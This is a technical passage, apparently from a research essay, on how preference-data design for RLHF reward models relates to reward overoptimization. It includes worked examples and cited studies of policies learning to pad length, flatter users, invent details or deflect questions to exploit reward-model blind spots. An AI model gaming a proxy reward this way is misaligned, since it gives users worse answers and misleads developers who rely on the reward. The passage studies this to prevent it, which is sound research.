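| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
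| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 judge. Active selection looked much better for Gemma-2B with DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, because some of the random runs collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models. The active runs did badly in the last row of the table, which is evidence against this. Also, with only three runs, a single collapse can dominate an average. Active selection took about 181 seconds per cycle on one processor, compared with 9 for random selection, though the difference would matter less if people were supplying the labels.

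These studies differ in which responses the developer could choose from. Responses from 30 different models vary widely, so choosing well can help a lot. The current policy's responses are more alike, and a random sample already represents what the policy writes.

The selection rules differ too. *ActiveDPO* (2025) explains why picking the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps can stop working. Early on, many of those predictions are wrong, so the labels correct them. Later, the rule mostly selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But Melikidze and colleagues also favoured large gaps and did well, so this can't be the whole explanation. The budget may also matter. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that one method beat random pairs at large budgets and a different one did at small budgets.

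For blind spots, the main weakness of this evidence is that most of the scores are averages. A reward model could be badly wrong about a small group of responses and still get a good average score.

### Reweighting the labels

If the design gives pair $i$ a share $\xi_i$ of the labels and the developer will use the reward model on that pair with frequency $\rho_i$, the developer can multiply the pair's loss $\ell_i$ by $\rho_i/\xi_i$. The average loss is then

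$$\sum_i \xi_i\,\frac{\rho_i}{\xi_i}\,\ell_i = \sum_i \rho_i\,\ell_i,$$

which is the loss on the distribution that matters. This is called importance weighting. Sugiyama (2005), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, uses it for linear regression, and Bach (2006), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Generalized Linear Models*, extends it to models that include logistic regression.

For example, take the cubic reward $2x^3-x$, a straight-line fit by least squares, and two possible pairs.

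| Pair | Slope between true rewards | Share of labels | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.056 |
| $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | −0.5 | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |

Without weights, the fitted slope is 0.96, so the model ranks the closer pair incorrectly. With weights, the slope is $-0.24$, which gives the best straight line for this use. The model then ranks the closer pair correctly but gets the extreme pair wrong, because reweighting changes the fitted line but doesn't make the reward linear.

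The weighted slope has a standard error five times as large, because it depends almost entirely on a tenth of the labels. If we treat comparisons as linear, 1,000 reweighted labels give about as much precision as 130 labels collected in proportion to use.

A developer who plans to reweight can choose queries to suit the reweighting, as Sugiyama and Bach both do. In this example, the weighted slope is most precise if the extreme pair gets 9.5% of the labels. This takes about 4% fewer labels than sampling pairs in proportion to use. Most of the advantage of concentrating on the extreme pair came from assuming that the straight-line model was correct.

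Reweighting also has no effect if every label is on $(-1,1)$, because all the labels then get the same weight and the slope stays at 1.

The weights can be extreme for language models. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times more likely. A few such weights would outweigh the rest of the data. Capping them limits the noise but brings back some of the bias.

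### Testing the fit

Another option is to test whether the fitted model agrees with the labels. Suppose annotators compare pair $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, prefer the first response in a share $\hat\omega_i$ of those comparisons, and the model predicts a share $q_i$. A standard lack-of-fit test adds up the discrepancies:

$$X^2=\sum_i n_i\,\frac{(\hat\omega_i-q_i)^2}{q_i(1-q_i)}.$$

If the model is right, $X^2$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus the number of fitted weights. A much larger value is evidence against the model.

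Suppose the true reward is $x-x^2$, and 80% of the labels compare the two ends, 10% compare the left end with the middle, and 10% compare the right end with the middle. About 330 labels then give a 90% chance of rejecting the straight line at the 5% level. If all the labels compare the two ends, no degrees of freedom are left to test the fit.

Sloman and colleagues recommend a more general test, published by White in 1982, which compares two estimates of the information matrix. The estimates should agree if the model is right, but with a single pair they agree exactly whatever the true reward is. Held-out labels from the same design don't help either, because the model predicts those correctly too.

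In most preference datasets, each pair has only one label, so the analyst has to group pairs before comparing predictions with results, and the choice of groups matters a lot. A common check groups them by predicted win rate. With the reward $x-x^2$ and random pairs, the fitted line predicts that a response longer by 1 wins 72% of the time, and on average it does. But the longer response wins 88% of the time when the lengths are $x=-1$ and $x=0$, and only 50% when they are $x=0$ and $x=1$. These pairs all have the same predicted win rate, so they fall in one group, where the errors cancel and the check doesn't detect them. Grouping the same pairs by their average length would reveal the curve.

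### Testing a particular alternative

A developer who suspects a particular error can test for it by choosing queries where two rival models, each fitted as well as possible, make the most different predictions.

The best comparisons for telling a line from a quadratic are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with half the labels on each. About 60 labels then give a 90% chance of detecting the curve in $x-x^2$, compared with 330 for the earlier design. But this design estimates the slope less precisely. If we treat comparisons as linear, it needs 3.4 times as many labels as the earlier design to estimate the slope equally well.

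But the test can find only the kinds of error that the rival model allows. The cubic $2x^3-x$ would still pass as a straight line. Barlas and colleagues note that many robust design methods assume the true model is on a known list of candidates. R-IDeA avoids this assumption by training its own rival, but that rival may be wrong in the same places as the original model.

Ghosh and colleagues, who proved that one unusual option can make an efficient linear bandit algorithm fail, also propose an algorithm that first samples some options and checks whether the rewards are consistent with a linear model. If they are, it runs OFUL, the standard linear method. Otherwise, it switches to a method that estimates each option's reward separately.

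The algorithm provably keeps the low regret of OFUL when rewards are linear, and its average loss still shrinks to zero when departures from linearity affect many options. But the algorithm can't reliably find a single unusual option. For example, a test that samples 11 of 1,000 options has about a 1% chance of including it. The fallback is also expensive for reward modelling because it needs labels on every response.

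### Random audits

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can audit the reward model with random queries from the distribution on which it will be used, whether or not the original design covered them. The developer keeps the labels for these queries out of the fit. In a mixture design, part of the representative share can be used for this audit.

Suppose a blind spot contains a fraction $p$ of the responses. The chance that $n$ random responses all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, the developer needs

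$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of responses in the blind spot | Random responses needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A comparison includes two responses, so if the developer draws them independently, about half as many queries are enough.

A single query in the region isn't enough to detect the error, because one choice provides little evidence. Suppose the model predicts that one response wins 73% of the time, when people are actually split evenly. A 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about 43 such comparisons. If they make up 1% of the audit, the developer needs about 4,300 queries in total. That assumes the analyst knows which comparisons to group together. Checking 100 groups, each making up 1% of the audit, with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, takes about 9,000 queries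 in total.

These numbers are large mainly because the developer doesn't know where the error is. A developer who suspected that the reward model overrates padding could compare medium and long responses directly, and 43 labels would be enough.

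## How does an unqueried region lead to reward overoptimization?

When the design leaves a region of comparisons unqueried, the reward model's scores in that region depend on the assumed shape of the reward. Training a policy then raises the probability of whatever the model scores highest, including anything it overrates. This makes training far more effective at finding a blind spot than a random audit, which can miss one for thousands of queries.

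### A policy that learns to pad

Suppose the true reward is $r(x) = x - 1.5x^2$, which rises until $x = 1/3$ and then falls. The shortest and longest responses have true rewards of $-2.5$ and $-0.5$. If annotators compare only these two, they prefer the longest 88% of the time, and the fitted slope converges to 1, so the learned reward is $x$.

Suppose a policy starts by writing responses at $x = 0$, and training moves it steadily to $x = 1$. The learned reward rises from 0 to 1. The true reward rises to 0.17 at $x = 1/3$, falls back to 0 at $x = 2/3$, and ends at $-0.5$. Both rewards rise until $x = 1/3$, so even a developer who could see the true reward would have no reason to stop before then.

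The policy ends up at a response that annotators saw many times, and the line correctly predicts how it compares with the shortest one. But the line underrates the responses in between. At $x = 0$ the true reward is 1.5 above the average reward at the two ends, and the line predicts exactly that average, so the policy leaves this region.

If annotators had instead compared only responses at $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the slope would again be 1 and the policy would follow the same path, but it would move from the labelled region into one where the model overrates every response. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward hacking as a shift towards responses that the preference data barely constrain.

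### What the KL penalty changes

With the learned reward $x$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(x/\beta)$. Suppose the reference policy's lengths are roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Multiplying a normal density by $\exp(x/\beta)$ moves its mean to $m = 0.01/\beta$ without changing its standard deviation. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then $50m^2$, and the average true reward changes by $m - 1.5m^2$.

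| Penalty $\beta$ | Average $x$ (gain in learned reward) | Gain in true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 5.6 |
| 0.015 | 0.67 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.0125 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 32 |

A strong penalty keeps the policy from going far enough to do damage. The best value here is $\beta = 0.03$, but a developer would need to know the true reward to find it. The choice of $\beta$ would matter less if the learned reward were correct, because the optimal policy for the true reward has an average length of $1/(100\beta + 3)$, which never exceeds $1/3$ however weak the penalty.

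The penalty also doesn't change how the learned reward ranks responses. The learned reward of the longest response, $x = 1$, is two thirds of a unit higher than that of the response at $x = 1/3$, while its true reward is lower by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of the longest response relative to the one at $1/3$ by about 800, when it should divide it by about 800. This does little harm at first only because the reference policy almost never writes anything that long.

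If we write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

$$d\,(0.14 - 0.03\,d),$$

a steady rise minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Researchers had found a curve of this form in language models several years ago.

### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

People who trained language models had often noticed overoptimization, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked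 the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning (RL). The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each proxy. Roughly, $a$ measures how much true quality each step of optimisation buys at the start, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the peak and the safe distance. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. But the first one, fitted to data with $n$ up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

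Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, and in the RL runs $a$ was about the same for every size. The effect of data was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training for four passes over the same labels instead of one made no difference, but using four times as many labels helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

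Changing the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, as in the length example. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Their reasoning is that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer responses are better learns to favor longer responses in every case. They didn't test this explanation directly, though in other experiments they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

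Whether the problem shows up depends heavily on how strongly one optimises. In the length example, the longest of eight reference responses has an average $x$ of 0.14, and the longest of 1,000 has 0.32, both on the rising side of the curve. A best-of-eight test like Zhao and Jun's would therefore show a healthy gain from a reward that ruins the policy under stronger optimisation.

### What later studies measured

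The same pattern appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to win rates from DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on response length when they extrapolated, so a model with limited capacity seems to behave somewhat like a straight-line fit. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

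Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had given no formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired the responses, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ selection to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192.

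The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the data are also consistent with growth in line with $\log M$, but they clearly rule out growth with $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

Their theory explains the slow growth, and it also has something to say about unqueried responses. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit a given prompt. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, its expected gain in true reward is at most

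$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Because the rewards are independent, labels give no information about responses that were never compared. The policy can gain only by choosing among the responses that were. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. The bound also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify optimising the policy by only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

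This assumption is the opposite of the linear model's, under which data on two responses can be informative about all the others. If every response suits the prompt and the developer uses all 300,000 comparisons on a single pair, the policy can gain at most about $0.56\sigma$, the average advantage of the better of two random responses. With 300,000 separate pairs, the ceiling is about $5.2\sigma$. Real rewards are somewhere between the two assumptions, so how much a concentrated design limits the policy's gain depends on how much similar responses have in common.

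Policies can exploit equally accurate reward models in different ways. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against two proxies with matched accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward reflected no gain in true quality, and the gold reward levelled off. Neither proxy checked facts, but one rewarded confident details and the other rewarded signs of diligence. In 97% to 100% of test questions, policies trained on the first made up details about things that don't exist. Policies trained on the second deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

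The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on validation data than models that only give an answer, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. A developer who compares two designs by the held-out accuracy of the resulting reward models could therefore pick the worse one.

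### Responses that annotators rarely compare

Missing data can cause overoptimization even when the choice model and the reward class are both correct. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once.

Under Bradley-Terry, the third response wins that one comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood fit gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first, because nothing in the data contradicts this. A policy that maximises the learned reward then always picks the third response and gets a true reward of 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-response problem in which this kind of failure has a probability of at least 0.09. The 0.09 comes from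 a pair that annotators compare once on average. They compare it exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is about 10%.

One remedy is to move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each pass over the training data. For a pair with many comparisons, the reward gap reaches the right value before the labels have moved much. For a pair with few comparisons, the label drifts to one half before the gap can grow, so the two rewards stay nearly equal.

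Zhu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic-HH prompts, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary training, but kept rising with smoothed labels.

This failure comes from variance, and an optimal design is a good way to prevent it. A D-optimal design for a model with a free score for each response would give each of the three pairs about a third of the 1,001 comparisons. The estimated gap between the first response and the third would then have a standard error of 0.1, and the third response would almost never come out ahead.

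Smoothing does not help in the length example. Annotators compare one pair thousands of times, so the labels are reliable and the slope still converges to 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to variance in the preference data, but they accept that bias may also contribute.

### How optimisation amplifies a rare error

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives what happens when the learned reward is partly right. Suppose it equals $wq + (1-w)s$, where $q$ is a response's true quality and $s$ is some irrelevant property that the preference data happened to reward. Under the KL-regularized optimum, the share of responses with quality $q$ changes by a factor proportional to

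$$\exp(wq/\beta)\; m(q), \qquad m(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp((1-w)s/\beta)\,\big|\,q\big],$$

where the average is over the reference policy's responses with quality $q$. The first factor favours good responses. The second depends on how the irrelevant property is distributed among responses of each quality.

If $s$ is independent of $q$, then $m(q)$ is constant and the policy still improves. Gao and colleagues likewise remark that independent noise alone doesn't make true quality fall. Overoptimization happens when some bad responses have very high values of $s$, even if such responses are rare.

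Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, nearly all of the rest are plainly bad, and one in 1,000 is a bad response with a trick that the reward model rewards. The learned rewards are 0.4 for a good response, 0 for a plainly bad one and 0.6 for a bad one with the trick.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of good responses |
|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.03 | 39% |
| 0.02 | 2% |

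At $\beta = 0.1$, training looks very successful. The trick's reward advantage of 0.2 over a good response multiplies its relative probability by only $e^2 \approx 7$, which is too little to offset its rarity. At $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the trick dominates the responses.

The trick would appear in about 20 of 10,000 random comparisons. An optimal design might do better or worse than random sampling. If the trick shows up as an unusual value of one of the model's features, the design includes many comparisons that contain it, and the developer learns that people dislike it. If the features don't represent the trick, the design gives no preference to comparisons that contain it and may include none.

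### Ensembles and pessimism

A common way to handle missing data is pessimism, which lowers the reward of a response when the reward model is uncertain about it. Pessimistic methods often measure this uncertainty by how much an ensemble of separately trained reward models disagrees.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One model that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean, so the mean isn't pessimistic. Using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

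Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from a single formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

with the average taken over the plausible rewards. As $\beta$ grows this approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the lowest score. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Suppose four models give a response a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 5. The mean is 1.8 and the lowest score is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 1.2, but the variance rule gives 0.5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores.

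Ensembles take extra memory and computing power, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. Another option is to fine-tune a single reward model to be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while a policy trained without the penalty on the original reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking.

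When the data cover the relevant responses well, pessimism may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that using the estimated reward directly then achieves the same order of sample efficiency as a pessimistic method. An optimal design usually doesn't provide this coverage, so perhaps it should always be paired with pessimism. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses conversations and annotators by the D-criterion and then computes a pessimistic policy.

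But the usual pessimism fails in the length example. After 10,000 comparisons of the two ends, the slope has a standard error of 0.015. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the slope from 1 to 0.97, and the policy still moves to the longest response. An ensemble of straight lines has the same problem.

Pessimism would work if the candidate rewards also included curved ones. Every reward of the form $x + c(1-x^2)$ fits the end-point comparisons equally well. Relative to its value at $x = 0$, where the policy starts, such a reward is $x - cx^2$. If the developer allows any $c$ from 0 to $C$, the worst case is $x - Cx^2$, and a policy that maximises it stops at $x = 1/(2C)$ or at the end of the range, whichever comes first.

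| Largest curvature considered, $C$ | Where the policy stops | True reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.13 |

Guessing too high a value for $C$ does little harm in this case, while guessing too low is disastrous, which is a decent argument for guessing high. But the labels contain no information about $C$, so no amount of end-point data can improve the guess. Using an ensemble of neural networks amounts to an implicit guess, determined by the range of functions its members learn, and it's hard to know in advance whether that range includes the true reward.

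### How much of this is the design's fault?

Overoptimization is common even when the data are not chosen by optimal design. Gao and colleagues found it using ordinary samples of responses, as did Aouad and colleagues. It also occurs without label noise. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the labels always matched the gold model's scores. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the peak still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way.

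Reward overoptimization can occur without a learned preference model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained on rubric scores. On one medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Shortcuts are another cause of overoptimization. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) discusses reward models that learn to favour length, an agreeable tone or flattery because the preferred answers in the training data tended to have these properties. If most preferred answers agree with the user, a reward model can fit the data well by rewarding agreement. The paper's method penalizes correlations between the reward and a list of such properties.

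An optimal design might help when features are correlated in the pool. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and long answers are usually also accurate. For given variances, the determinant of the information matrix is largest when the two features are uncorrelated. A D-optimal design therefore favours comparisons that separate them, such as a long wrong answer against a short right one, which show whether people care about accuracy or length. But if the annotators are biased towards long answers, the design will only measure their bias more precisely. Gao and colleagues also mention this gap between what people choose and what they intend, but their experiments left it out.

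Even in the length example, the design is only part of the cause. As with the earlier quadratic, a least-squares line fitted to random pairs also has a slope of 1, so it leads to the same overoptimized policy. The difference is that the end-point design makes it impossible to notice the curve from the data.

Deployed reward models are neural networks, whose features change during training, so they needn't extend a straight line across the gap. Shen and colleagues had good results with D-optimal selection on a network's last layer, and they conjecture that it works because the embeddings are already close to linear features. If so, the assumed model is nearly right and blind spots should be small. But a network can fit the labelled comparisons perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere, in ways much harder to predict than a line's errors. The larger proxies in the 2022 experiments overoptimized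 less, so the extra flexibility seems to help on balance, at least with ordinary samples.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the data collection design and then measures the true reward past its peak during policy optimisation. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) lists the effect of data design on later policy optimisation among its open questions.

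The film-review experiment by Han and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a concentrated design makes the reward start to fall sooner, but it didn't test this directly. Their design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baseline, which is evidence against the idea that optimal designs generally make results worse. However, with only 175 labels, variance probably dominated the error.

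Researchers could test this directly with existing tools. From one pool of responses, they could choose three equal-sized sets of pairs, one by a D-optimal design, one at random and one by a mixture of the two. They could then label the pairs with a gold model and train the same proxy on each set. Best-of-$n$ selection with a large $n$ would give values of $a$ and $b$ for each design.

If this argument is right, the D-optimal design should have the higher peak when there are few labels, because it reduces variance. With many labels and a rigid reward model, its peak should stop improving, while the peak from random or mixed data should keep rising, provided the developer uses those data to enlarge the model. With a large network trained end to end, it's hard to say which design would have the higher peak.

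## Does labelling the trained policy's own outputs close the gap?

A developer who doubts a reward model can collect more comparisons after training a policy on it. The developer samples pairs of responses from the new policy, has annotators label them, refits the reward model and trains again. Sampling from the current policy is called on-policy collection, and repeating the whole cycle is called iterated RLHF. Each round labels the kinds of responses that optimisation has led the policy to produce, so nobody has to guess in advance where the reward model is wrong.

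### Why the queries land on overrated responses

Suppose the learned reward is $r + e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. The policy trained under the KL penalty is then the best policy reweighted by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Overrated responses are therefore too common, and they appear in the next batch of queries at the same inflated rate.

Suppose the best policy would write a certain kind of response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy writes it about 150 times as often. About 200 of the trained policy's responses are then enough for a 95% chance of including one, while a random audit of the best policy's responses would need about 30,000. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that an optimised policy may write responses that were absent from the original preference data. On-policy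 collection adds those responses to the data.

### A straight line that swings back and forth

In the earlier example, the true reward is $x - 1.5x^2$, the comparisons of the shortest and longest responses gave a slope of 1, and the policy moved to $x = 1$. Its new responses are all close to $x = 1$, where the true reward has a slope of $1 - 3x = -2$, so a straight line fitted to the new labels alone also has a slope of $-2$. This line ranks long responses correctly against one another, but it scores the shortest response highest, which is the worst one available. The next policy therefore produces very short responses, where the local slope is 4, and the refit after that moves the policy back to the longest responses.

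The KL penalty can damp these swings. Suppose again that the reference policy's lengths are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Training on a line of slope $\theta$ moves the average to $0.01\,\theta/\beta$, and pairs from a policy with average $m$ give a least-squares slope of $1 - 3m$. The average therefore changes from round to round as

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{0.01}{\beta}\,(1 - 3m_t).$$

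| Penalty $\beta$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.015 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | −1 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the policy reaches the ends of the range in rounds 3 and 4. When $\beta$ is above 0.03, the swings die out and the average settles at exactly the best policy's average. The line is still wrong for most responses, but its slope is right for the responses the policy produces. So on-policy labels can make even a badly misspecified reward model usable, provided each round changes the policy only a little.

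Keeping the old data stops the swings, but only by leaving the policy where it was. If half of the comparisons are between the two ends and half are between $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1$, the wide pair again dominates the fit, and the least-squares slope is 0.99.

The pooled data become useful once the developer adds an $x^2$ term. The old pair sets the coefficient on $x$ to 1, and the new pair's slope of $-1.85$ then sets the coefficient on $x^2$ to $-1.5$. These coefficients match the true reward, so the policy moves towards $x = 1/3$ although nobody has labelled a response there. The new pair alone couldn't have determined both coefficients, since many combinations of them give the same local slope.

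### Iterated training in simulations

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a similar case in which the policy chose a point in a 50-dimensional space. Only three of the coordinates affected true utility, which had a single sharp peak. A linear reward model was updated on the policy's latest choice in each of 300 rounds. The policy kept drifting along the 47 irrelevant coordinates, and its true utility fell.

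They then used neural reward models for 4,000 rounds, with five random seeds. With two layers of 32 units, the policy stayed far from the peak. Using two layers of 256 units largely fixed this. Keeping every past sample also largely fixed it, but keeping only the last 500 did not reliably help. One remedy was enough here, while the length example needed both a richer model and the old data. This may be because even a small network is much more flexible than a line.

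The effect is milder in language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and used a much larger gold reward model to label the comparisons. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some overoptimization remained and most methods gained little after the third round.

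Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that gain must come from having four times as many labels, especially as Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. But overoptimization was also much weaker with reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons, even though they had no more labels than the first reward model and the policy restarted from the same point each time. This is fairly direct evidence that labels on the trained policy's outputs are more useful than labels on the original policy's outputs, although this version of the experiment had only four seeds.

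Instability can also come from the preferences themselves. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that rewards each response by its average win rate against the sampled responses. For the earlier cycle of A, B and C, with its two-to-one majorities, the paper's analysis implies that the policy circles among the three responses without settling if sampling is purely on-policy, the reference policy is fixed and the KL penalty is below about 0.096. A stronger penalty or a share of off-policy samples restores convergence.

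Developers sometimes also replace the reference policy with the latest one after each round. Chen and colleagues show that this makes the method unstable under cyclic preferences, however strong the penalty is. When the preferences have a consistent order, the policy collapses onto the top response, so its samples become nearly identical, leaving little to compare.

### How fast on-policy labels can work when the model is right

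On-policy labels also reduce variance, even if the reward model has the right form. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They measure coverage by the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the best policy's responses is at most $C$ times that of the sampling policy's. They take the worst case over all policies within a distance $R$ of the best one, so if $C$ is large, the starting policy's responses may hardly vary in some direction that matters.

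To bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$, a developer who samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels on the hardest problems. With on-policy sampling, the first batch still needs about $C$ labels, but it moves the policy closer to the best one. A closer policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The total is of order

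$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 39,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry choices, labels that follow the true preferences, and a best policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a reference-policy term and a constant for each prompt. Kim and colleagues say the results still hold, with an extra error term, if no policy in the class is exactly right.

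Better coverage can't explain any gain in the length example. The reference policy and every policy trained on a straight line have the same spread of lengths, so $C$ is 1 from the start. The new labels still change the fitted slope from 1 to $1 - 3m$. They help because the line is wrong, a case the theorem rules out by assumption.

Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat. Its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 32% to 45% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41% after three passes over data from the starting policy. In a summarisation task, the model kept improving over five on-policy rounds, but when trained on the first round's data it soon levelled off and then got worse. However, the on-policy runs also had several times as many labels, because each round used newly labelled pairs.

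### Representative pairs and informative pairs

These results seem to conflict with the synthetic tests by Han and colleagues, in which drawing both responses from the reference policy did worst. Their reference policy put most of its probability on a few responses, and the true rewards were close together, so most comparisons were between responses of similar quality. The assumed model was also correct, so a representative sample had no bias to remove.

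On-policy pairs have the same weakness. A policy that has settled near $x = 1$ produces pairs like 0.9 and 1, and estimating a slope from that pair takes about 170 times as many labels as estimating one equally precisely from the two ends. The two ends are the most informative pair under the assumed model, but their slope is the wrong one for this policy, so the developer learns little from them about the responses the policy now writes.

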